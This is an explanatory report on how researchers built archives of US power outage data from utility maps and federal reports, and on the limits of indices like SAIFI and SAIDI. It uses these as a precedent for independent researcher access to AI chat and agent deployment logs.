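# Power outage data as a precedent for giving independent researchers access to AI deployment logs

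## Outage records and AI deployment logs: what they contain and who holds them

Power outage data are the records that electric utilities make when their customers lose electricity. AI deployment logs are the records that an AI company stores about its system in real use: what users typed, what the system answered, what actions it took with software tools, and which exchanges the company's safety checks flagged. In both cases, a private company initially holds the detailed records, and people outside it would like to study them. Outsiders have been trying to study outage data for longer, so those data are an obvious place to look for a precedent for opening AI companies' logs to independent researchers, meaning people who neither work for the company they study nor need its approval to publish.

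Dunn, Sohn and colleagues (2019), in *Exploratory analysis of high-resolution power interruption data reveals spatial and temporal heterogeneity*, built the best-known archive of outages in the western United States by repeatedly copying what a utility posted on its public website. They knew of no regulation that required the posting. They then used their findings to argue that researchers should get better access to the detailed records that utilities still kept to themselves.

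### One interruption, three public sources

The electricity industry's standard definition of a power interruption is the complete loss of electricity to one or more customers. An interruption lasts from when they lose service until they get it back.

Suppose a branch falls across a neighborhood line at 2:10 p.m. and 400 homes lose power. The utility learns of it from an automatic alarm or customers' calls, sends a crew, and restores power to everyone by 3:40. Oregon's administrative rule *Electric Interruption Records* gives a good idea of what the utility then has to record: the operating area, the substation and circuit, the times when power went off and came back, the number of customers affected, the cause, the protective device that cut the current, and the equipment involved. If the crew restores power in stages, the utility must document them. It must keep these records for at least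 seven full calendar years.

Illinois has a narrower but more detailed rule. The Illinois Commerce Commission's *Specific Record-Keeping Requirements* cover only utilities with 100,000 or more customers, and only interruptions that affect ten or more of them, along with large power fluctuations. But the utility must also record what it did to restore service, fix the cause and prevent a repeat, as well as any compensation it paid to affected customers. Utilities keep these records for at least five years.

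These records are granular, meaning that each one describes a single event rather than a total or average of many. Both rules require a utility to write and keep the records, but neither covers public disclosure. An outsider in the United States can readily get one of three other things instead.

The most familiar is a set of yearly averages. Utilities send them to the Energy Information Administration (EIA), the federal government's energy statistics office, which publishes them by utility, by state and for the country. As EIA defines them, there are three:

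- SAIFI, the System Average Interruption Frequency Index, is the number of interruptions the average customer had in the year.
- SAIDI, the System Average Interruption Duration Index, is the number of minutes the average customer spent without power in the year.
- CAIDI, the Customer Average Interruption Duration Index, is the average number of minutes it took to restore service, so it describes the typical wait for customers who did lose power.

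Dividing SAIDI by SAIFI gives CAIDI. All three exclude momentary interruptions, and the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC, 2026) sets the cutoff at five minutes.

If the utility with the fallen branch serves 100,000 customers and has no other outages that year, its SAIFI is 0.004, its SAIDI is about 22 seconds and its CAIDI is 90 minutes. None of these figures shows where, when or why the power went out. National figures are calculated the same way. EIA's *Hurricanes in 2024 led to the most hours without power* (2025) reports that US customers went without power for an average of 11 hours in 2024, over about 1.5 interruptions each, and that hurricanes and other major events accounted for 80% of those hours.

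Sources differ on whether utilities must report these numbers to EIA. Dunn and colleagues described the reporting as voluntary, while Concentric Energy Advisors' *Customer Focused Reliability Metrics* (2026) says many US utilities must include them in an annual filing. Many states also impose their own requirements.

The second source is government reports of large events. The U.S. Department of Energy's *Electric Emergency Incident and Disturbance Report* (form DOE-417) is clearly mandatory whenever an event meets one of a list of criteria. For example, a utility must report the loss of service to more than 50,000 customers for an hour or more within six hours, and a physical attack that causes major interruptions within one hour. Small outages, such as a fallen branch cutting power to 400 homes, are not reported. The department may publish the basic facts, such as the area, the times, the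 number of customers and the type of cause. It can withhold the narrative of what happened to the extent that an exemption in freedom-of-information law applies.

Those homes do appear in the third source, the outage map, a utility's public web page showing current interruptions. Pacific Power, a utility in the western United States, typically updates its map every 15 minutes. It blurs the locations to protect customers' privacy, so a single pin may stand for more than one outage. *Power Outages by Distribution Point*, the DC GIS data layer behind a live map of Washington, D.C., has fields for the number of customers affected, the start time, the cause, the status of the repair crew, the estimated time of restoration, and the latitude and longitude. These fields cover a large part of what Oregon requires a utility to record, but the layer has no field for the substation, the circuit, or the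 actual time of restoration.

Map quality varies by utility. Dunn and colleagues found that a few utilities gave point locations, while most gave only a count of affected customers by ZIP code, county or municipality. No regulator oversaw how often utilities updated their maps or how small an outage they showed. Dunn and colleagues thought utilities most likely posted the maps to keep customers informed during outages. The maps show only current outages. The 400 homes disappear from the map soon after 3:40, so anyone who wants a history has to have copied the page at regular intervals. The record built from those copies is an outage archive.

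### One conversation, one agent task

The core of an AI company's conversation log is the user's messages and the system's replies, plus any images or other media. *Grounding AI Policy* (Nicholas, 2024), a report for the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US nonprofit, gives the example of a user who asks a chatbot to write an email demanding an overdue payment.

Besides the text, the logs contain metadata, or information about the exchange. Some of it describes the conversation: timestamps, a session identifier, the version of the AI system, errors, refusals, violations of the company's usage policy, and whether the user asked for a new answer or flagged the old one. The rest describes the user and may include an identifier, the device and the location. Nicholas excluded this personal metadata when proposing what companies might share, because it makes users too easy to identify.

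Even a detailed log may not show why a user made a request. The person asking for the payment email could be running a scam or trying to get money back from an acquaintance without a confrontation, and the words would be the same. A utility's outage record has a field for the cause of an interruption, which an engineer who has seen the fallen branch can fill in, but a chat log has no field for the user's purpose, so whoever reads it has to guess.

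AI agents, which are systems that plan and act towards a goal with limited human input, leave longer logs. An agent might, for instance, find and fix a fault in a company's software. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) breaks down such a log. The paper covers logs from benchmark tests, but an agent working for a customer goes through much the same stages, except for the grading at the end.

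An AI agent's run starts with inputs: the task, any constraints, the available tools and the standing instructions from the company that built or deployed the system. The underlying model then produces text, often including written reasoning, and usually calls a tool, such as a web search, a file editor or a program that runs code. The result or error message feeds into the next step. This loop can run for a handful of steps or for thousands, until the agent submits its output or reaches a limit on time or cost.

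A record of the output alone would miss most of this. Kirgis and colleagues point out that one coding agent may fail because of a small syntax error and another because it deleted an entire branch of the code, but pass/fail scoring doesn't distinguish between them. They give particular weight to the written reasoning because it often contains signs of what the agent is about to do.

The company that runs a popular chatbot usually holds the logs. Nicholas reviewed the privacy policies of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Bing Copilot and Grok and found that all five companies monitored how people used their systems, including for policy violations. However, many of these services offered some business customers an arrangement under which the company keeps no data. When people download a model and run it themselves, there may be no central company that can see what they do with it.

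The record of an AI agent's activity can also be split between companies. *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024) distinguishes the deployer, which runs the agent, from the provider of a tool that the agent uses. If an agent books flights through a travel site, the deployer's log better shows how the site's responses changed the agent's behavior, while the travel site's log better shows what the agent did to the site. Where several agents work together, an investigator may need to combine logs from more than one company. An interruption on a local power line rarely poses this problem, because one utility runs the line, sends the crew and writes the record.

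### Usage data and incident records

People who ask for "the logs" may want usage data or an incident record. Usage data are deployment logs, or summaries of them, used to study what people do with an AI system. An incident record consists of the logs and findings about one event in which an AI system caused or nearly caused harm.

The main argument for usage data is that it can show which harms are happening and how often. Researchers can list many harms that a chatbot might cause, but a regulator with a limited budget needs to know how common each one is. In Nicholas's best example, Google stopped its Gemini chatbot from answering questions about elections anywhere in the world after researchers reported that leading chatbots gave wrong information about US voting. Without knowing how many people had been asking Gemini about elections, and what they asked, nobody outside Google could tell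 whether the restriction prevented more misinformation than useful answers. Usage data might also reveal harms that no one had thought to look for.

An incident investigator needs to find out why one thing went wrong, and a representative sample of a million ordinary chats doesn't help with that. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers and deployers store complete inputs and outputs by default, for both the model and the other parts of the system, along with timestamps, anonymized user and session identifiers, location data and a record of which component did what. Under this proposal, an initial incident report could contain a redacted version of the logs, or only the parts that reveal nothing about the user. Investigators who needed more detail would get more complete logs.

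Researchers can study logs only if they still exist. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, as of October 2025 the company kept chats for up to 30 days if the user had declined to let it train on them. If its safety systems flagged a chat, it could keep the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven. So if a harm came to light in the sixth week after one of these users' chats, an investigator might find the conversation only if an automatic check had already flagged it. *Visibility into AI Agents* mentions a "no-logging" provision at Google under which logs lasted 72 hours. Oregon's seven-year period for outage records is much longer, but those records don't contain private details such as people's medical questions. As a compromise, *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* suggests storing logs longer for agents in settings where incidents are more likely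 or could be more severe, even before anyone has reported one.

Electricity has rough counterparts to both AI usage data and incident records. An outage archive resembles usage data because it covers thousands of small events and is valuable for the patterns among them. The DOE-417 report is closer to an incident record. Evidence that outage archives proved useful therefore mainly supports opening usage data, and a further argument is needed for access to incident files.

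### Compulsory, granular, open to whom

How useful a record is to an independent researcher depends largely on whether the law requires the company to release it, whether it is granular, and who may see it. A record can have any combination of these properties, which are easy to confuse.

A recent decision in California shows why it helps to ask separately whether outage reporting is compulsory, how detailed it is and who receives the data. CPUC's *Decision Adopting Unified Investor-Owned Utility Customer Reliability Report* (2026) requires Pacific Gas and Electric, Southern California Edison and San Diego Gas & Electric to report the start and end time of each outage and details such as the number of medically vulnerable customers affected. From October 2027, they must also send updates between the annual reports. Those updates are compulsory and detailed, but the utilities send them by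 secure file transfer to the commission's own staff.

| Record | Does the law compel release? | Is it granular? | Who may see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly averages | For many utilities | No | Anyone |
| DOE-417 report | Yes | Yes, but mostly for large or serious events | Anyone for the basic facts; the government for what it withholds |
| Live outage map | Not by any rule Dunn and colleagues knew of | Often, though many maps give only area counts | Anyone, while the interruption lasts |
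| California's interim updates, from October 2027 | Yes | Yes | Commission staff |

AI deployment logs are more granular than anything in the table, since they can preserve a person's exact words. When Nicholas looked into access in August 2024, no major AI company had publicly shared chat logs with outside researchers or published meaningful figures on how people were using its products. AI companies also had no equivalent of the outage map, which utilities kept up for their customers' convenience and a researcher could quietly copy.

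## How researchers built archives from live outage maps

A program can archive an outage map by saving its contents every few minutes. Dunn and colleagues wrote one that visited about 30 utility websites, every nine minutes on average. On each visit it recorded the time, the location of every interruption on the map, and the number of customers without power there. Together the utilities served about 40% of US electricity customers. The team had only the public pages, so they could not confirm that their record was complete.

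For the analysis they chose one utility because its map gave a point location for each interruption. They describe it only as a company in the western United States with nearly 5 million customers in 900 ZIP codes. Between June 1, 2014 and May 31, 2017, the software gathered 16 million observations from this map in about 120,000 snapshots. Each observation is one location without power at one moment, so an average snapshot had about 130 of them. The snapshots averaged 13 minutes apart rather than nine, which suggests that the software visited this site less often than the average or that the collection had gaps.

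### Turning snapshots into interruptions

To build a history of interruptions from the snapshots, Dunn and colleagues grouped consecutive snapshots with at least one customer out at the same point into a single interruption. The interruption starts at the first snapshot in the group and ends at the next snapshot with no customers out at that point. Its size is the largest number of customers out in any snapshot in the group.

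The fallen branch cut off 400 homes from 2:10 to 3:40. If the software checks the map at 2:06 and every nine minutes after that, it first finds the 400 customers out at 2:15. They are still out at 3:36 but no longer listed at 3:45, so the archive records an interruption from 2:15 to 3:45. Both times happen to be five minutes late, so the duration of 90 minutes is correct. With this spacing, the duration of any one interruption can be wrong by up to nine minutes in either direction, though the errors should mostly cancel over thousands of interruptions.

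The map may also lag behind events. TNMP, a Texas utility, tells customers that its map shows an outage within about 20 minutes of it being reported and removes it within about 20 minutes of power coming back.

Crews often restore power in stages, so the team calculated lost time by multiplying the number of customers out in each snapshot by the minutes until the next one, then adding the results. If the crew had reconnected 250 of the 400 homes at 2:58, the 3:00 snapshot would have shown 150 still out, and the sum would be 24,750 customer-minutes, compared with a true total of 25,500.

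Researchers counted how many customers lost power by adding every later increase to the starting number. This method can undercount when some customers regain power while others at the same point on the map lose it. If 50 homes regain power between two visits to the map and 50 others lose it, the count does not change and the archive misses the second 50. *Quantifying Power Systems Resilience Using Statistical Analysis and Bayesian Learning* (2025) raises the same problem with county totals, which do not identify the customers without power.

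Dunn and colleagues thought they had missed few changes, because the count at a given interruption changed only about once every 170 minutes, far less often than the software visited. This is reasonable for interruptions the software caught, but the calculation could not include any that began and ended between two visits. About 10% of the interruptions in the archive lasted under ten minutes, and the team warned that sampling may have distorted the durations of those shorter than half an hour.

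### The check against federal reports

The team could partly check the archive against the federal DOE-417 reports, which have a threshold of 50,000 customers. No single interruption in the archive reached that threshold, because a big storm damages lines in many places and each place has its own point on the map. So the team added up all the customers without power across the utility's territory and found 14 periods when the total exceeded 50,000 for at least an hour. Eleven coincided with incidents in the federal data. The other three, all from the winter of 2017, did not appear there, and the team could not tell why.

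One of the 11 federal reports gave the number of customers as unknown. That leaves ten to compare:

| Period | Most customers out at once, from the archive | Customers affected, from the federal report | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Winter 2014 | 74,000 | 84,000 | −12% |
| Winter 2015 | 64,000 | 65,000 | −2% |
| Fall 2015 | 57,000 | 56,000 | +2% |
| Winter 2017 | 104,000 | 106,000 | −2% |
| Winter 2017 | 78,000 | 87,000 | −10% |
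| Winter 2017 | 74,000 | 75,000 | −1% |
| Winter 2017 | 61,000 | 64,000 | −5% |
| Winter 2017 | 168,000 | 169,000 | −1% |
| Spring 2017 | 130,000 | 100,000 | +30% |
| Spring 2017 | 90,000 | 88,000 | +2% |
| All ten | 900,000 | 894,000 | +1% |

The totals agree to within 1%, which Dunn and colleagues took as a sign that their data represented what had happened. Seven of the ten events also match to within 5%. But the close agreement in the totals is partly luck, because one large overcount offsets several undercounts. Without the event that affected 130,000 customers, the archive's total is 3% below the federal figure.

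That event is also odd because the archive's figure is larger than the federal one. The federal figure should be larger, since it should include everybody who lost power during the event, while the archive's figure is the peak at one moment. Unrelated interruptions elsewhere in the territory may have raised the archive's count, or the utility may have filed a rough estimate.

Both columns also come from the same utility. Their agreement is good evidence that the software copied the map properly and that the map broadly matched what the company told the government, but it can't reveal a mistake that the utility made in both places. The check covers only the worst hours, 14 periods that contained 8% of the interruptions in the archive. For ordinary interruptions, the main public figures were the utility's yearly averages. The team plotted the 2015 averages beside its own data, but an average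 can't confirm that the archive recorded any particular interruption correctly.

### Oak Ridge's national archive

Meanwhile, the federal government was copying outage maps on a much larger scale. After the Northeast blackout of 2003, it took several hours to estimate that more than 50 million people had lost power, and the Department of Energy wanted to track outages live across the whole country. Oak Ridge National Laboratory built EAGLE-I (Environment for Analysis of Geo-Located Energy Information) to do this, mainly for emergency managers. Brelsford, Tennille and colleagues (2024) released EAGLE-I's stored outage history to the public in *A dataset of recorded electricity outages by United States county 2014–2022*.

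The department could already compel reports of large outages through DOE-417. For small ones, it mostly used the same method as Dunn and colleagues, and later added some data-sharing agreements. EAGLE-I's software visits about 400 websites every 15 minutes. In 2018 it covered 339 utilities serving 86% of US customers, and by 2022 it covered 456 serving 92%. Most of the utilities still missing were small, rural, municipal ones that posted nothing the software could read.

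No rule sets a format for outage maps, so the Oak Ridge team had to write dozens of programs to read them. Of the utilities it collected from, 210 reported outages by county, 191 as points on a map, 36 by ZIP code and 10 by areas they drew themselves. The team converted all of these to the number of customers without power in each county every 15 minutes. Where a ZIP code or drawn area crossed a county line, the team divided the customers between the counties in proportion to land area, without accounting for where people live.

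This made the utilities comparable but lost the detail in those 191 point maps. In *Extracting Resilience Events from Utility Outage Data*, Ahmad and Dobson (2025) used both EAGLE-I and detailed public records from Massachusetts utilities. The Massachusetts records have the location, start and end of each outage. EAGLE-I has only a running count for each county, from which nobody can recover the individual outages. In the EAGLE-I data, Ahmad and Dobson counted an event only when more than 30 customers in a county were out, partly because the count sometimes got stuck at a low value.

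The software often misses short outages. The Oak Ridge team estimates that a ten-minute outage has a two-in-three chance of being on the map when the software checks it, and a five-minute outage has a one-in-three chance.

Keeping the collection running takes a lot of work. In more than 70 million visits between 2017 and 2022, the software logged about 500,000 failures to read a page and 268,000 failed connections, and it timed out waiting for a page about 60,000 times. Timeouts typically happen when a map has many outages or visitors, as in a severe storm, so some of the gaps fall when the data would be most interesting. The next visit usually fills these gaps.

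Errors that raise no alarm are harder to deal with. A utility may launch a new map but leave the old page running, so the software keeps copying an outdated count. Staff therefore check each week for utilities whose count hasn't changed in more than four days. Before each Atlantic hurricane season, they spend about two months comparing every utility's map with the data. They also correct errors that users report, and some emergency officials can overwrite a figure directly. The public files don't mark which numbers were corrected.

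To help users judge the data, Brelsford and colleagues calculated a Data Quality Index for each year from 2018 to 2022:

DQI = 0.4*S* + 0.3*E* + 0.2*C* + 0.1*P*

Each part runs from 0 to 100. *S* is the share of collection runs that finished without an error, *E* is the share for which collection was switched on, and *C* is the share of customers covered. *P* scores the geography of the source, with 100 for county totals, 75 for points, 50 for ZIP codes and 25 for other shapes. County totals score higher than points because the final data are counts by county. *S*, *E* and *P* are averages that give large utilities more weight.

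The index rose over the five years, mainly because more runs finished without errors. But it does not measure whether the utility's own numbers were right, and a program that successfully reads an abandoned map still adds to *S*. The team published the index only for ten large regions, partly to avoid exposing individual utilities, so it is of little use for studying a single county.

Later users have found problems at that level. In *Forecast lead time and the timing of crew deployment*, Golkar, Alves de Oliveira and Alipour (2026) found 79 counties where more customers had at some point been without power than EAGLE-I listed in total, in the worst case by a factor of 12.5. Coverage was also very thin in the early years. In 2014 the median county had data on only 9.3% of days, and that year's file has about an eighth as many rows as the 2015 file.

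For all that, EAGLE-I is free, national and still growing. Oak Ridge National Laboratory (2026) has released the data for 2025.

### Volunteers with a scraper

A researcher can archive one utility's outage map without a laboratory. *Tracking PG&E outages by scraping to a git repo* (Willison, 2019) describes a script that downloaded the data file behind Pacific Gas and Electric's map every ten minutes and saved it over the previous copy. Willison kept the file in Git, a tool programmers use to track changes to their code. Git preserves every earlier version, so the file's edit history became a public outage archive.

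PG&E gave each outage an identification number, so Willison could follow it from one snapshot to the next without assuming, as Dunn and colleagues did, that all records at one location belonged to the same outage. In October 2019, PG&E deliberately cut power across northern California as a precaution against wildfires. Willison's snapshot from 4:10 p.m. on October 10 showed 545,706 customers without power. But PG&E had published no guide to the file, so Willison had to guess what some of the fields meant, including which time zone the times were in.

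The archive also has a gap. According to the project's page, *pge-outages*, one version ran from 2019 to 2022 and the current one started on February 4, 2024, and nobody can now copy the map as it appeared in the months between.

Open Kentuckiana (2019), a volunteer group, used Willison's format to save a snapshot of a Kentucky utility's outage map every 15 minutes, and *dte-outage-tracker* did something similar for DTE in Michigan. In New York, Eckstrom, Murphy and colleagues built a crawler that began reading street addresses off Con Edison's map in July 2020. They described it in *Outing Power Outages* (2022) and put the results online for anyone to download.

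A hobbyist in the Berkeley Hills built the most detailed of these archives, wanting to know whether the power was more reliable a few blocks away. *Power Outages in SF Bay Area (Part 1)* describes the search for existing data. PG&E's map showed outages as outlines around small groups of houses, but its published history was close to county level. Willison's archive omitted the outlines because they took up 100 megabytes per snapshot. California's Office of Emergency Services republished the outlines under a public-use license, but said in reply to an email that it kept no history. The hobbyist then started keeping one on an old computer in a closet.

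*Methods for Nine Months of Unplanned PG&E Electricity Outages* explains how this worked. A server downloads the state's files every two minutes, although they change only about every 12, because frequent downloads show more precisely when a change occurred and allow faster recovery from a corrupted file. It stores a file in full only if the contents are new. Software then divides the map along the edges of the overlapping outage outlines, so that every house within a piece has the same outage record, and adds up the outage hours for each piece. The result is often accurate to the individual customer, which raises privacy questions that county-level counts do not.

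The state's feed also fails at times, and on January 23, 2026, it stopped updating for eight hours. The hobbyist counts at most one hour of outage between consecutive snapshots so that such gaps don't inflate a neighborhood's total, but this also makes a real outage during a gap look too short. Some outage outlines are wrong. Parts of the Yosemite Wilderness, which has no electric service, were recorded as having 193 hours of outages.

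This project had records to check against besides the utility's reports to government. The archive showed that an outage at the hobbyist's house on December 29, 2025 lasted 1 hour 57 minutes. PG&E's text messages implied about two hours, and the house's hourly electricity readings had estimated values for the same part of the night. Readings from four friends' houses also mostly matched the archive. The sample is tiny, and the texts and readings also come from PG&E, but the readings are at least a separate record of whether a particular house had power.

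### Archives for sale

PowerOutage.us, the best-known commercial archive, also began as a hobby. Founded in 2016, it now tracks more than 900 utilities and says it covers 96% of US customers. It stores everything it collects because, by its account, no utility releases detailed historical data. This fairly describes what most researchers face, though the Massachusetts records that Ahmad and Dobson used are an exception.

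PowerOutage.us lets anyone view its website for free but charges for historical data. On its price list, historical data start at $199, with the full price depending on the request, and a live data feed costs $10,000 to $15,000 a year. Nonprofits can get at least 40% off. In *Our Mission*, PowerOutage.us promises free enhanced access to utilities, regulators, emergency managers and the media, among others, but it does not list academic researchers as a group. Some researchers have paid for the data. *Spatiotemporal distribution of power outages with climate events and social vulnerability* started with four years of purchased data at ten-minute intervals but excluded the first year, 2017, because too much of the country was missing.

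Buyers of PowerOutage.us data get more frequent snapshots than EAGLE-I offers, and sometimes finer geography, but the data has the same weaknesses. *Association of social vulnerability factors with power outage burden in Washington state* found that the areas in the data varied by utility and over time, and that the totals for customers served were unreliable. One reason, according to PowerOutage.us' *Frequently asked questions*, is that where a utility doesn't publish how many customers it has in an area, the company substitutes the largest outage it has ever seen there. The largest outage in such an area therefore always appears to have cut off every customer, even if most still had power.

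### Where copying breaks down

An outage archive is only as good as the utility's map, which the utility can change at any time. Daily Energy Insider reported on a new map from Rocky Mountain Power, which serves Utah, Wyoming and Idaho. The old map showed only outages affecting more than 500 customers, while the new one included outages affecting a single customer. An archive that spanned the change would show many more small outages even if the grid had stayed the same. Changes can also reduce detail. In 2019, a handful of large utilities in EAGLE-I switched from county totals to totals for areas they drew themselves, which made the data less precise.

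The archives mostly lack the causes of outages. Dunn and colleagues' software saved none, and the EAGLE-I files have no column for them. Con Edison's map did give causes, but Eckstrom and colleagues found that many were still under investigation when their crawler read the map. If an engineer identifies the faulty part after the outage has left the map, the cause appears only in the utility's records.

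Researchers also can't always tell a period without outages from a failure in data collection. EAGLE-I's public files leave out zeros, so a missing row may mean that every customer in the county had power or that collection failed, and Brelsford and colleagues do not distinguish the two. *Operational early warning of thunderstorm-driven power outages from open data* (2025) cautions that even a recorded zero may be a connection failure, so it checks the data against DOE-417 reports. PowerOutage.us saves a new row only when the count changes, so a steady count can look the same as a feed that has stopped updating.

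Researchers have to choose how to treat these blanks. Filling them with zeros makes the grid look more reliable than it was, while carrying the last count forward can make an outage look longer than it was. Golkar and colleagues did neither and excluded the blanks. After removing the counties with the poorest reporting, they divided 2022 to 2024 into six-hour windows for each of the remaining 2,491 counties, and 46.3% of those windows had no data.

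## What yearly averages hide about power interruptions

A researcher who has no outage archive usually has to study ordinary interruptions through SAIFI, SAIDI and CAIDI. The formulas come from Standard 1366, a voluntary guide by IEEE (2012), a professional body for electrical engineers. If interruption *i* cuts off *n*ᵢ customers for *r*ᵢ minutes each, and the utility serves *N* customers in all, then over a year:

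- SAIFI = Σ*n*ᵢ / *N*
- SAIDI = Σ(*r*ᵢ × *n*ᵢ) / *N*
- CAIDI = SAIDI / SAIFI = Σ(*r*ᵢ × *n*ᵢ) / Σ*n*ᵢ

Suppose a utility serves a valley town with 8,000 customers and a hill town with 2,000. Over the year, everyone in the valley town loses power twice, for 30 minutes each time, and everyone in the hill town loses it once, for ten hours. That makes 18,000 customer interruptions and 1,680,000 customer-minutes, so SAIFI is 1.8, SAIDI is 168 minutes and CAIDI is about 93 minutes. Every interruption lasted either 30 minutes or ten hours, so no customer waited close to 93 minutes for the power to come back.

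CAIDI can also get worse when service gets better. If tree trimming spares the valley one of its two interruptions, SAIFI falls to 1.0 and SAIDI to 144 minutes, but CAIDI rises to 144 minutes because the hill town's ten hours now carry more weight in the average. Something similar happened in Chattanooga, where the utility installed 1,200 automated switches and sensors. *Reliability Metrics and Reliability Value-Based Planning* (Eto, 2018) reports that SAIFI there fell from 1.42 to 0.69 between 2010 and 2015, and SAIDI from 112 to 61.8 minutes. Dividing SAIDI by SAIFI shows that CAIDI rose from 79 to 90 minutes, probably because the switches dealt with the easy interruptions and left the slow repairs.

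Staged repairs can distort CAIDI in the other direction. In one of IEEE's examples, a line with 1,000 customers fails, comes back in stages, and then fails again for 800 of them. Those 800 count twice, which lowers CAIDI to 44.7 minutes, although every customer spent at least 65 minutes without power.

Engineers wrote the standard knowing that averages lose detail, so they included some indices that count customers instead. CEMI is the share of customers who had at least a given number of interruptions, and CELID is the share who were without power for at least a given number of hours. In the two-town example, CELID for eight hours is 20%, meaning a fifth of customers were without power for at least eight hours. But these indices require a record for each customer, and the engineers noted that most utilities found this difficult.

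### How long interruptions last

Interruption durations varied widely in the archive that Dunn and colleagues copied from one western utility's map. They roughly followed a log-normal distribution, which means that their logarithms form a bell curve. The geometric mean, which is also the median in such a distribution, was 95 minutes. The geometric standard deviation was 3, which is a ratio, although the paper prints it as a number of minutes. About two-thirds of interruptions should therefore last between a third of 95 minutes and three times 95 minutes, or from about half an hour to four and three-quarter hours.

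The arithmetic mean was 180 minutes, almost twice the geometric mean, because a small number of very long interruptions raised it. About 70% of interruptions were shorter than 180 minutes. In nearly 8%, some customers were still without power after eight hours.

Most of this follows from the two numbers 95 and 3. The logarithms of the durations have a mean of μ = ln 95 ≈ 4.55 and a standard deviation of σ = ln 3 ≈ 1.10. Then:

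- The arithmetic mean is exp(μ + σ²/2) = 95 × exp(0.603) ≈ 174 minutes.
- Eight hours is 480 minutes, and (ln 480 − μ)/σ ≈ 1.47. About 7% of a bell curve lies more than 1.47 standard deviations above its center, so about 7% of interruptions should last longer than eight hours.
- For 180 minutes, the same calculation gives 0.58 standard deviations, so about 72% of interruptions should be shorter.

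These results are close to the recorded values of 180 minutes, nearly 8% and about 70%. The formula fits short interruptions much worse. It predicts that 2% last less than ten minutes, but 10% of those in the archive did, perhaps because of the gaps between snapshots.

A utility that published the spread of its durations alongside the average would therefore let outsiders recover much of the lost detail, as long as its durations were also roughly log-normal. The table compares three imaginary utilities whose interruptions all last 174 minutes on average:

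| Geometric standard deviation | Median duration | Longer than 8 hours | Longer than 24 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 137 minutes | 3.5% | 1 in 3,000 |
| 3 | 95 minutes | 7% | 1 in 150 |
| 5 | 48 minutes | 7.5% | 1 in 60 |

Interruptions lasting more than a day are about 50 times as common at the third utility as at the first, but the average does not show this difference. Dunn and colleagues recommended that utilities publish the variance as well as the mean, and suggested adding the median or geometric mean.

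The utility would need to calculate the spread on the same basis as CAIDI. The 180-minute mean counts each interruption once, whether it affected one home or 400. CAIDI counts each affected customer, so a 400-home interruption has 400 times the weight of a one-home interruption. CAIDI for this archive was 170 minutes, which is close to the mean, but the two figures could differ widely at another utility.

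Even an outsider who knew the spread could not tell whether the long interruptions were scattered at random or hit the same few neighborhoods every winter. Similarly, when an AI company publishes a low overall rate of some harm, the rate may still be high among a small group of users.

### Small interruptions and terrible days

About 70% of the interruptions in the archive affected a single customer, and 80% affected no more than ten. Because SAIFI and SAIDI weight each interruption by the number of customers affected, single-customer interruptions have very little influence on either.

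These percentages depend partly on what counts as one interruption. Dunn and colleagues counted every point on the map separately, even when one storm caused many of them. Ahmad and Dobson have since developed a way to group outages into events by time and location, which gives a better picture of a storm's overall effect.

Time without power was concentrated in a few days. Over three years, the worst five days accounted for 20% of SAIDI and the worst 30 for half of it. The 14 periods when more than 50,000 customers were out at once made up 40% of SAIDI but only 13% of SAIFI, because their interruptions tended to be long. Ten of those periods fell in 2017. Without that year's data, their share of SAIFI drops to 6%, so one rough winter and spring can change the averages considerably.

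The worst days in winter had a SAIDI 10 to 100 times that of the worst days in other seasons, but the researchers found no seasonal difference when they looked at single hours. They concluded that winter was worse because outages built up over several hours, not because more customers lost power at once.

Interruptions also varied by time of day, peaking at about 8 a.m. and occurring roughly ten times as often in the morning as at night. Dunn and colleagues suggested that planned maintenance might explain this, but they could not confirm it from the map data. An earlier national study by Hines and colleagues, which used federal reports of large incidents, had found that most began in the afternoon. The western utility may have been unusual, or large failures may have different causes from small ones. Either way, someone with only the federal reports could easily misjudge when ordinary customers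 lose power.

The differences between places were the most striking. Dunn and colleagues calculated CAIDI for each of 700 ZIP codes, leaving out those with fewer than 50 interruptions. It ranged from 10 to 1,000 minutes, compared with 170 minutes for the whole territory. They could not calculate SAIFI or SAIDI by ZIP code because the map did not give the number of customers in each one. The archive can therefore show where repairs were slow but not where customers lost power most often.

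Chance probably explains some of this range. When most interruptions affect one customer and a few affect hundreds, a ZIP code's CAIDI may depend largely on how long two or three big ones lasted. Dunn and colleagues concluded that restoration times differ characteristically from place to place, but they did not estimate how much of the variation would even out over a longer period. A hundredfold range still seems too large to be chance alone, and customers in the slow ZIP codes could not have learned from the utility's average that restoration was slow there.

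### Setting major event days aside

When a few days account for so much of SAIDI, it is hard to tell whether routine service is improving. Standard 1366 has a rule that separates the exceptional days from the rest:

1. Take the utility's SAIDI for each day of the past five years, leaving out days with no interruptions. An interruption that runs past midnight belongs to the day it started.
2. Take the natural logarithm of each value.
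3. Calculate the average of the logarithms, α, and their standard deviation, β.
4. Set the threshold for the next year at exp(α + 2.5β). Any day with a higher SAIDI is a major event day.

Utilities then calculate their indices with and without those days. IEEE illustrates this with artificial data modeled on a real utility, using one month of history instead of five years to keep the example short. In that month, α is −0.555 and β is 1.90, so the threshold is exp(4.20), or about 66.7 minutes. One day in the following January exceeds it, with a SAIDI of 237 minutes. January's total is 287 minutes with that day and 50 without it.

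Thresholds at real utilities can be much lower. In Eto's example, one utility's threshold, based on data from 2011 to 2015, was 3.4 minutes, and four days in 2016 exceeded it.

The rule uses logarithms because daily SAIDI, like the duration of interruptions, is roughly log-normal. If it used the mean and standard deviation of the raw values, it would pick out far more days at some utilities than at others. With logarithms, every utility should have about 2.3 major event days a year, because 0.62% of a normal distribution lies more than 2.5 standard deviations above the mean. In practice utilities have more, because days with very high SAIDI are more common than they would be in a log-normal distribution.

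The working group chose the multiplier of 2.5 by judgment, because it generally picked out the same days that experienced engineers would have chosen. *Evaluating the Performance of the IEEE Standard 1366 Method* (2016) tested several alternatives on a large sample of utilities and found none that was better for all of them. Each made the adjusted figures steadier from year to year for some utilities and less steady for others, sometimes by a large margin. IEEE (2022) has since issued a new edition of the standard, and EIA still uses major event days in its statistics.

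The rule is useful because storms and routine faults call for different responses. Major events left the average U.S. customer without power for nearly nine hours in 2024, compared with nearly four hours a year over the previous decade. Other interruptions usually add up to about two hours a year, according to EIA. Without the split, the 2024 total could be mistaken for a collapse in everyday service.

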